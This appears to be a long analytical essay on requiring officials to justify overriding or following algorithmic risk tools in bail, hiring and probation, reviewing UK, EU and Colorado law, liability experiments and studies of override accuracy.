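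The shift of responsibility is clearest in a Detroit case, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noting that the detective and commanding officer had since faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

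The Detroit officers' mistake was accepting the match, so a duty to explain overrides would not have applied to them. This is a serious criticism of a duty that covers only rejections, but it is different from the objection that the duty blames the wrong person.

Green proposes a two-stage process instead. An agency would first write a report showing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. It would test the oversight in experiments, ideally with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments can't use it until the council has discussed their reports in public and agreed.

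An agency should know whether its tool works even if every officer is as careful as possible, so the case for that procedure doesn't depend on officials being bad at oversight. Green makes a related argument that even perfect oversight could not justify a tool with an unjust purpose, and might make the tool harder to get rid of.

It also doesn't follow that agencies should drop override reasons, because the reasons let detained people and their lawyers see why an officer chose detention, even if officers are bad at spotting the tool's errors. But if an agency offers the reasons as protection against those errors, Green's standard requires it to show that they give that protection, and few agencies could.

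Others have reached conclusions close to Green's. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which people attach accountability to visible results although the important choices were made earlier, when somebody designed and authorised the system. Although his main concern is software that runs city services continuously, the point applies to Marsh's tool. She can reject its recommendation for one man, but she can't add a field for threats or suspend the tool until somebody does. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that somebody must hold that power.

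### A public body's duty to inform itself

English law already places a duty on the institution to gather the information it needs for a decision, and that duty long predates these tools. In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether it could make a reasonable selection without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister lost because he had not done so.

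Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this Tameside duty covers AI tools. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the public body should check the facts of the case and also make reasonable inquiries into whether the tool is suitable and reliable. The more it relies on the tool, the more it should inquire. This matters because the statutory safeguards that have applied to solely automated decisions since February 2026 do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

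A claimant would still find it hard to win. The public body first decides what to investigate and how thoroughly, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. It isn't enough that further inquiry would have been sensible; the missing information has to be so central that the decision was irrational without it. Judges set out these rules in a case about the reburial of Richard III, and judges in a later immigration case added that the information matters more when the authority has wide discretion.

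The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review when fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a tool's reliability becomes central to the decision once an authority relies on it heavily. That is plausible for an agency that bought its tool on the basis of a sales brochure. The test would do less about an agency with one weak study, because a court might well find that a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with that study. An authority could also argue that its officials barely rely on the tool. The Home Office has described IPIC as only suggesting which case to take forward next.

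Override reasons could make that sort of defence harder. Suppose 40 officers write that the tool has no field for threats, and the agency never looks into it. A lawyer could use their notes, which were meant to hold the officers to account, as evidence that the agency knew of a gap in its information and did nothing. No court seems to have tested this argument.

### Does following the tool protect the person who follows it?

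If people punish officials more for wrongly overriding an algorithm than for wrongly following it, officials have a selfish reason to follow it and will need stronger grounds before they override it. The best evidence on this comes from mock malpractice cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

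Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on court-appointed medical experts instead of lay juries. The table lists the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, tool followed | Standard dose, tool rejected | Unusual dose, tool followed | Unusual dose, tool rejected |
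|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The later paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

In 2020, doctors who gave the same dose to the same patient were rated 1.22 points higher if the tool had recommended that dose, whether it was standard or unusual. In the American repeat, the advantage was 0.42 points for both doses. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the advantage was only about a third as large. The two studies recruited through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently, so it isn't clear that attitudes changed. In Germany, the advantage was statistically reliable only for the standard dose among the public and only for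 the unusual dose among physicians.

The results fit the critics' fear, but they are limited evidence of how a court would decide, because participants read a short story and heard no expert witnesses. In 15 of the 16 groups, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so people mostly thought the doctor's decision was defensible even when it went against the tool. The patient was always harmed, so a doctor who rejected the advice always turned out to be wrong. The experiments did not test how people treat an official whose override proves right.

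Research on radiologists supports the same conclusion. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told how often the AI was wrong. An agency could do the same for its officers by printing the tool's error rate beside the officer's name on each override record, where a judge or journalist would see it.

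The radiologist's procedure also mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants. Nearly 75 per cent of the mock jurors thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care if the radiologist reviewed the scan once, but only 53 per cent thought so if there were two reviews, although the mistake was the same. Visible care seems to reduce blame, and a specific written reason for overriding the algorithm might too, but none of these experiments gave jurors one to read.

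Fear of liability may also fade with use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were wary at first of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it.

Findings about doctors may not apply to officials. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, examined the concern that fear of punishment makes decision-makers rely too much on algorithms. They ran two survey experiments about judges on three representative American samples and report no support for their hypotheses. The public may therefore not treat Marsh the way mock jurors treated a cancer specialist.

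### Judges who departed from the sentencing guidelines

American federal judges provide a historical test of personal exposure. The federal sentencing guidelines work a little like a recommendation tool, combining the seriousness of the offence with the defendant's criminal record to give a range of months in prison. In 2003 judges generally had to sentence within that range unless they found grounds to depart from it, and they already had to state their reasons for departing. This makes the test more useful, because the change was mainly in who read the reasons and what could happen as a result.

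That April, Congress passed the PROTECT Act, a bill mostly about crimes against children. It required judges to put specific reasons for a departure in the written judgment. Appeal judges, who had largely deferred to the trial judge, now had to decide for themselves whether the facts justified the departure. Courts had to send the paperwork for every sentence to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, and Congress could obtain those files. The attorney general had to either report most downward departures to Congress, with the judge's name, or adopt policies for prosecutors to oppose such departures and report them internally. Attorney General John Ashcroft chose the policies. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting information on individual judges could look like an attempt to intimidate them.

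Departures became less common. According to the Sentencing Commission, judges sentenced within the range in about 65 per cent of cases in the 2002 fiscal year and about 72 per cent in the 2004 fiscal year, up to a Supreme Court ruling in June that threw the system into doubt.

It is hard to tell whether judges changed their behaviour because someone was watching, because too much else happened at once. Congress abolished some grounds for departure and told the Commission to make departures substantially rarer, so some sentences that would once have been lawful no longer were. Prosecutors had orders to resist departures, and they may also have changed the plea deals they offered. The share of sentences within the range had begun to rise slightly before the Act. The Commission had only recently started to separate departures that prosecutors supported from the rest in its counts, so it is hard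 to trace judges' own choices back very far. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and struck down the stricter standard of appeal, which left only a short period to study.

Even if exposure caused the whole fall, the figures don't show whether the lost departures were good. Exposure also doesn't necessarily remove discretion. A judge who wanted a shorter sentence could sometimes find that the crime involved a smaller quantity of drugs, which lowered the sentencing range and made a departure unnecessary. Marsh could similarly edit the facts she gives the tool.

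The Act does show how an institution can combine all the pressures that critics fear. Its reporting rules singled out downward departures, so a judge who was too harsh faced less scrutiny than one who was too lenient. An agency would create the same imbalance if it published a league table of officers who release people against the tool's advice.

### Why supporters want records at both levels

Supporters can accept most of Green's proposal and still want Marsh to sign. A report that a council approves in January may show that a tool is accurate and that officers use it well on average. But only Marsh, and not the report, can explain why a man spent the night of 12 March in jail when the tool had recommended release.

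The institution needs the individual records too. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring a tool after they adopt it, for instance by tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. Written reasons would help explain any disparities the agencies found.

This reply is right, but agencies may adopt only the cheaper half of it. Adding a reason box to a screen costs little. Testing a tool, publishing the results and defending them in public costs much more, and the agency may have to abandon a tool it has already paid for. The missing records that Mulligan and Bamberger report suggest that agencies are likely to neglect this more expensive half.

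A modest remedy would be to record the institution's part in the decision as well as the officer's. Marsh's record names only her and Kowalski. An extra line could give the name of the manager who approved the tool, the date of its last test and the facts it is known to leave out. A journalist looking for somebody to blame would then find three names, and the man's lawyer would know whom to ask about the missing field for threats.

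## The proposal to document agreement as well

Suppose Marsh and a colleague each release a man on the same evening, as the tool recommends. Marsh has read the arrest report and asked the arresting officer about threats, while her colleague has only glanced at the score before clicking to accept the recommendation. Their files look the same because each contains a recommendation, a matching decision and a login. If either man attacks somebody that night, an investigator can't tell from the file whether the officer considered the case or accepted the recommendation without thought.

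Supporters of a two-sided duty want the colleague to leave a record too. They argue that agreeing with the tool is also a decision. The colleague could have detained the man, and his signature released him just as Marsh's would have if she had overridden the tool. The mistaken arrest in Detroit came from agreeing with software. In an office that overrides 15 recommendations out of 100, every tool error that the officer misses is among the 85 it accepts.

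A two-sided duty also removes the pressure to agree that comes from unequal effort, but unequal blame can still create some pressure. With the earlier numbers, an officer who expects extra blame of 5 only for a wrong override still has to be 60 per cent sure that the tool is wrong before overriding it (15/25). If she expects the same extra blame for a wrong agreement she has signed, the threshold returns to 50 per cent (15/30).

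Organisations can easily overestimate their own scrutiny of automated decisions, as many British employers appear to have done. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had described their software as support for human decision-makers. The sample is small, but these employers had no obvious reason to think they were misdescribing their own hiring.

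### Three ways to record agreement

The simplest design requires a reason for every decision. Marsh's form opens whichever button she presses, so she has to write something even when she agrees, and it isn't obvious what. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a helpful comment on Colorado's new rules by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student. Thornhill separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. "High score because of three missed court dates" explains only the score. Marsh could explain why she is detaining the man by writing "Court confirms he missed all three dates this year, and he has no address".

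Under another design, the official records a judgment before seeing the tool's output. The software hides the score until Marsh has read the file and entered "release" or "detain". If the recommendation matches her entry, she signs without giving an explanation. If it differs, she chooses between them and explains her choice. She has to explain it even if she switches to the tool's answer, because otherwise switching would be easier than keeping her own.

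This design separates two kinds of agreement that look the same in an ordinary file. Marsh may have reached the tool's answer independently, or she may have changed her mind because of its recommendation. An agency could count how often officers change their minds because of the tool and check whether they were right to do so.

An officer can cheat by entering whatever she expects the tool to recommend. If it recommends release for four people out of five, she can enter "release" every time and explain herself in only about a fifth of her cases. A supervisor might notice that her first judgments match the tool much more often than her colleagues' do. The design also doesn't suit every tool. The Home Office's IPIC tool suggests which immigration case to take forward, so the official may open the file only because of the recommendation. Most prescribing alerts already follow roughly the order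 the design requires, because the doctor has chosen a drug before the warning appears.

An agency can also require reasons for only a random sample of agreements. In one out of ten cases where Marsh accepts a recommendation, the software prompts her to explain why. The prompt should appear only after she has clicked, because otherwise she could save her attention for the cases that will be checked. It should also appear immediately, because a week later she would be reconstructing her reasons from the file. Thornhill calls for records made at the time of the decision that show what the person considered.

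Sampling does little to reduce the pressure to agree. If writing a reason is a burden of 4 for Marsh, and each agreement has a one-in-ten chance of needing one, the burden of agreeing is 0.4 on average. Her threshold for overriding falls only from 0.7 to 0.68. Sampling mainly gives an agency information about how its officers agree.

### What the designs cost

Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations a month and overrides 150. Writing a reason takes two minutes, the upper limit Fleming and Broaddus set for their note, and reading it takes a supervisor one minute. Entering a first judgment takes 30 seconds. That judgment differs from the tool's in 200 cases, and officers keep their own answer in 150 and switch to the tool's in 50.

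| Design | Reasons written | Officers' time per month | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 150 | 5 h | 2 h 30 min |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 33 h 20 min | 16 h 40 min |
| Judgment before output | 200 | 15 h | 3 h 20 min |
| Overrides and one agreement in ten | 235 | 7 h 50 min | 3 h 55 min |

Requiring a reason for every decision adds a little over 28 hours a month to the officers' work, most of one employee's working week. Sampling adds less than three hours. Recording judgments first adds ten hours, and more than half of the total time for that option goes to the 1,000 short entries.

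The table leaves out the time an officer needs to read the file and form her own view. If officers have been approving recommendations without reading the files, and a proper reading takes five minutes, 1,000 files will take them about 83 hours. That would be by far the largest demand on their time, but reading the files was already part of their job. An agency that bought the tool to avoid this reading should say so and stop describing its officers as the safeguard.

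The agency can learn quite a lot about the office from the sample of 85 agreements, but much less about any one officer. If officers approve a fifth of recommendations without looking at anything else, the sample should contain about 17 such cases, give or take four. With ten officers, however, each would have only eight or nine sampled agreements a month, and an officer who approves a fifth of his cases this way would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none of those cases in the sample.

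### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, gives businesses a reason to keep evidence about agreement. It became law in May 2026 and replaced the state's 2024 AI law. It covers software whose output materially influences an important decision about someone, in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It excludes tools that only summarise or present information without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the Act can still apply when a person reviews each output before deciding.

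The Colorado Department of Law adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Matt Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Rule 6.2 concerns outputs such as a rank, score or recommendation about a person. If the employer reviewed such an output before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

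- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also counts.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

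If the presumption stands, a rejected candidate is entitled to a disclosure within 30 days explaining the tool's role. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review without AI within 45. The National Law Review (2026) notes that a review is required only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and that an employer that refuses one must support the refusal with specific evidence.

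The list does not require a manager to write a note after each decision. But an employer who wants to rebut the presumption needs evidence, and a note made at the time is the obvious kind. The National Law Review reported that the department was considering two standards in an earlier draft, the August proposals. Under one, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the person recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The other focused on independent review, authority and understanding, and the items that Staney quotes from the adopted rule are closer to that standard. An employer could presumably still use a judgment recorded beforehand as evidence of independent review.

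This is nearly the reverse of Marsh's duty. She has to justify rejecting the recommendation, whereas a Colorado employer has more to prove after following it, because a decision against the output is itself evidence of independence. Marsh's agency would be unwise to copy this exactly, because if agreeing took her 4 units of effort and overriding took none, she would override whenever she was more than 30 per cent sure that the tool was wrong (6/20). The list of evidence is still a good guide to what an agreement note should contain.

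The rules do not bind officials like Marsh in any case. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, in a cover letter sent with its October draft, the department stated that the Act does not apply to state and local governments but encouraged them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. Courts and jails can therefore treat Colorado's rules as a model to adapt.

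No one has tested the model in practice yet, either. As of early December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not final. The state's attorney general first has to give an opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Businesses have 60 days to correct a violation.

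### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

British data-protection law also bears on cases where officials agree with an algorithm. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, for example to produce a risk score like the one on Marsh's screen.

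If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must give the person affected information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organisation can avoid these duties by showing that its staff took a real part in the decision.

Reasons for overriding recommendations are poor evidence that staff are involved in an organisation's decisions generally. When an official rejects a recommendation, she has plainly affected the outcome, and hardly anyone would call the decision solely automated. Her involvement is in doubt when she accepts a recommendation, and a duty to explain only rejections produces no evidence about those cases.

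The Act does not require a written reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations that define when human involvement is or is not meaningful in particular kinds of case. These regulations could in principle make a record part of the test.

Matching rules for law enforcement appear in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), and would probably cover a British pretrial officer. A police force can leave out the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The standard for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or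 influence the decision", so a decision does not count as entirely automated even if an officer clicks "accept" without reading.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new law on 31 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft emphasises that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic. That standard concerns what a person does and does not require them to write down a reason. In its older guidance on AI, the ICO said more about records, advising organisations to analyse how often and why their reviewers accepted or rejected an AI system's output. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agreed and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed the output, their decisions might count as solely automated.

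The consultation on the new draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026), and it is unclear whether the ICO has since finalised the text. The ICO has reason to be specific about evidence, because its own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found that organisations were putting meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

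### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that authorities use in policing, migration and public benefits. Four of its articles concern oversight and logs:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically while it runs.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse an output.
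- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its own control for at least six months.

None of these articles requires officials to give a reason for overriding a recommendation or agreeing with it. Under Article 14, Marsh would need a working "detain" button and enough understanding of the tool to use it well. The logs could show that she pressed the button at 5.42 p.m., but they would not have to contain the voicemail.

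The Act comes close to requiring a record of agreement in one area, which is identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the logs to identify those people. Dismissing a match needs no such confirmation, so agreeing with the system takes more work than disagreeing. This suits the risk, because a false match can put an innocent person in jail, as it did in Detroit. National or EU law can lift the two-person requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate, which may weaken the safeguard where mistakes do the most harm.

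Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms their interests. On request, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not the official followed the output. An agency that keeps no record of why its officials agreed with the system might therefore struggle to give an honest explanation.

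The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both before and after those dates, an authority that wants reasons from its officials will have to write its own rule.

### Twice the boilerplate

Opponents of requiring officials to explain agreement as well as rejection expect the extra paperwork to produce more boilerplate. In the invented office, explaining every decision would mean writing nearly seven times as many reasons, and the hospital records suggest that people would be unlikely to write the extra 850 carefully.

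Reasons for agreeing are also harder to write well. A good override reason usually contains a fact that the tool missed. When Marsh agrees, there may be no such fact, and "nothing in the file contradicts the score" may be a true and complete reason. That reason would also fit hundreds of other files, so a supervisor can't use it to tell whether she read this one.

An agency can avoid much of this by asking officers what they checked instead of why they agree. "Read arrest report. Arresting officer reports no threats. Sister confirmed address" takes a few seconds to type, and a supervisor can verify each part. This is close to Colorado's rule, which includes a question about information other than the output. The form should also accept "nothing else checked" as an answer. If the agency punished officers for giving that answer, they would soon stop giving it, and the agency would lose a way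 to learn how often they rely on the score alone.

Empty agreement notes could do more harm than having none. An agency can more easily claim that its staff considered each case if it has signed notes than if the files are blank. In Britain, a regulator who believed the notes might conclude that the people affected had no right to the safeguards for automated decisions. The best protection is evidence that the officer doesn't write herself. If the software shows that she opened and closed 40 files in 20 minutes, an auditor has reason to doubt her notes describing telephone calls in all 40 cases.

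The extra notes could also make officers less careful with the existing ones. An officer who has written "no concerns" 30 times today may give as little thought to her one override reason. Sampling reduces this risk because it adds few notes. An agency could also tie the duty to the harm a decision does. New Jersey does this by requiring written reasons for every detention order, whatever the tool recommended. In the invented office, suppose 250 cases end in detention and officers release another 60 people against the tool's advice. Requiring a reason in those 310 cases would take ten hours and 20 minutes a month. It would leave 690 recommended releases without a note, including the careless one by Marsh's colleague. Sampling one in ten of those would add about two hours.

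Businesses object to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs for Colorado's October draft. It asked for a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules. The complaint about missing figures is reasonable, and it applies to public agencies as well. An agency could get better numbers than the invented ones above by running each design in a different office for a month and timing it.

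Staney describes the burden from a recruiter's side. Employers bought ranking software to get through candidates faster, and now they need evidence that somebody took enough time. Some will find that the software saved time mainly because recruiters stopped reading applications. They can go back to reading them, or accept that the tool is influencing decisions and give candidates the disclosures this requires. The second option may well be cheaper, and it is more honest than documenting a review that nobody carried out.

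## Are overrides usually mistakes?

Suppose Marsh's agency starts requiring officials to explain overrides in writing, and the number of overrides falls by half. The agency's decisions get better if most of the overrides that no longer happen would have been mistakes, but worse if most would have corrected the tool, even if officials give good reasons for the overrides they still make.

Suppose a decision has two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and officials override it in 100. Each override of a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision, and each override of a right one removes one.

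| Tool errors among the 100 overrides | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (officials choose at random) | 800 + 20 − 80 = 740 | 74% |
| 30 | 800 + 30 − 70 = 760 | 76% |
| 50 | 800 + 50 − 50 = 800 | 80% |
| 60 | 800 + 60 − 40 = 820 | 82% |

If officials reject 100 recommendations and 30 of those are wrong, they have some skill at spotting errors, because choosing at random would catch only 20. Their overrides still do more harm than good, because they also reject 70 correct recommendations. Overrides break even when 50 per cent of the rejected recommendations are wrong.

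The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for officials to be right in half of their overrides. If the tool is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, their overrides have to catch errors two and a half times as often as random overrides would. If it is wrong in 5 per cent, they have to catch errors ten times as often. The Saudi doctors had a much easier task because so many of their prescribing alerts were irrelevant.

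The break-even point changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If A is again the loss from a wrong agreement and R the loss from a wrong override, overrides break even when a share R/(A + R) of them correct the tool. Suppose a child-protection agency thinks that missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Overrides that add a visit then break even when 20 per cent (1/5) of them are right, and overrides that close a call break even at 80 per cent (4/5). If 30 of 100 extra visits find a child in danger, accuracy falls to 76 per cent, but the visits prevent 120 units of harm and cause 70, counting each unnecessary visit as one unit.

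### Outcomes that nobody observes

To find out which side of the break-even point an office is on, somebody has to judge whether its overrides were right. If Marsh releases a man the tool would have detained, her agency can see whether he comes to court, but if she detains a man the tool would have released, nobody learns what he would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the people officials selected for release.

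Suppose that 60 of Marsh's 100 overrides were detentions and 40 were releases, and that 30 of the 40 people she released stayed out of trouble. The share of her overrides that were right could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the 60 detained people would have caused trouble, to 90 per cent, if all of them would have. Her records can't narrow that range because they don't show what the detained people would have done if released.

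A researcher also can't simply fill in the missing outcomes with those of released people who had the same scores. Marsh may have released those people because they seemed safer in some way not recorded in the file. Their good behaviour would then make the tool's advice to release the others look safer than it was.

Hiring has the same problem, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. So does child protection, because when the agency closes a call, nobody investigates the family. The problem is smaller in probation, because people under supervision live in the community whatever their level of supervision.

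### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the roughly 16 per cent of defendants with the highest risk score for new crime. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18 per cent of all cases.

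The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes by using an accident of scheduling. Defendants came before whichever judge was on shift, so over time the judges saw similar people. The method has three steps:

1. Plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or whom police arrested again. Some judges released nearly everybody, so the line through the points needs only a short extension to reach a release rate of 100 per cent. There it gives an estimate of 14.7 per cent misconduct if every defendant had gone free.
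2. Repeat this for defendants at or below each risk score. The results estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had decided alone, at various levels of strictness.
3. Compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. A strict judge then gets no credit for detaining more people, only for detaining the right ones.

On this comparison, 10 per cent of the judges did better than the tool and 90 per cent did worse. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than a random choice, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 per cent.

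The result depends heavily on the method. If the researchers had used only best-case and worst-case guesses about detained people, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been between 0 and 98 per cent. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made worst-case guesses beyond that, the share was at least 87 per cent. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

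The comparison assumes that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. Although the law in that city allowed them to consider nothing else, a judge who released a man so that he could keep his job would look unskilled on this measure. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, which makes it less likely that hidden aims explain them.

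Despite these results, more than two-thirds of the releases against the tool's advice were correct by the simple count in the table above, which treats every mistake equally. Among all released defendants, 15.9 per cent got into trouble. The rate for people released against the tool's advice was 14.8 points higher than for those released in line with it, so it was below 31 per cent. Recommending detention for such people makes sense only if a missed court date or new crime is considerably worse than an unnecessary stay in jail. The researchers held the release rate fixed, so they didn't have to say how much worse.

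They also point out that releasing everybody would have produced a lower rate of misconduct than the judges achieved, 14.7 per cent instead of 15.9. But there would have been more incidents. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If all 1,000 had been released, about 147 would have done so.

Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main result. But the data end earlier, when the city stopped using the tool, at least temporarily, because of the pandemic.

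### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group, but could still hire whomever they liked. Workers stayed about 15 per cent longer on average once the firms used the test. But among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to overrule the test more often made worse hires.

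The researchers couldn't know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers' average results instead of judging each exception. This is a reasonable way to check managers' claim that they have useful information the hiring test doesn't capture. If their exceptions were usually based on such information, managers who made more of them should have hired better people. Length of stay is a narrow measure, though, because a manager might prefer an excellent worker for one year to a mediocre one for two.

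In the bail study, however, a judge's override rate did not predict the judge's accuracy, so supervisors can't always treat a high override rate as good evidence of poor judgment.

### Probation and parole

American federal probation has a system quite like Marsh's. A tool uses 15 risk factors to score each person from 0 to 18 and assigns one of four risk levels, which guide how closely an officer supervises them. Officers can change the level, but a supervisor must approve every change. Some changes follow a written policy, mainly for people convicted of sex offences. For any other change, the officer must write a comprehensive justification.

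*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the tool for 27,480 of them, or 10.6 per cent, and nearly always raised the risk level. About half of these overrides were discretionary.

The researchers then tested how well the levels predicted arrests in the next two years, before and after the overrides, and found that the overrides made the predictions worse. Their main measure was how often, given one person who was arrested again and one who was not, the first had the higher level. A coin toss would get this right half the time. When officers changed a person's level, they almost always raised it, yet 15.0 per cent of the people whose level they changed were arrested within two years, compared with 18.9 per cent of everybody in the study.

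Cohen and colleagues also review earlier studies from Canada and Ohio. In a Canadian study of about 26,000 adults, officers raised risk levels far more often than they lowered them, and the changes weakened the predictions for every measure of reoffending. In another, with 3,646 people, officers lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and prediction still got worse for the people affected. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, the decline in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the studies in the review found that overrides improved prediction.

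Everybody in the federal study was living in the community, so the researchers could observe arrests whatever the officer had decided. But closer supervision may stop someone from offending, and an override that worked would then look like a false alarm. A count of all arrests may also be a poor measure of overrides made under the sex-offence policy, because officers who follow it may be trying to prevent a rare but terrible crime.

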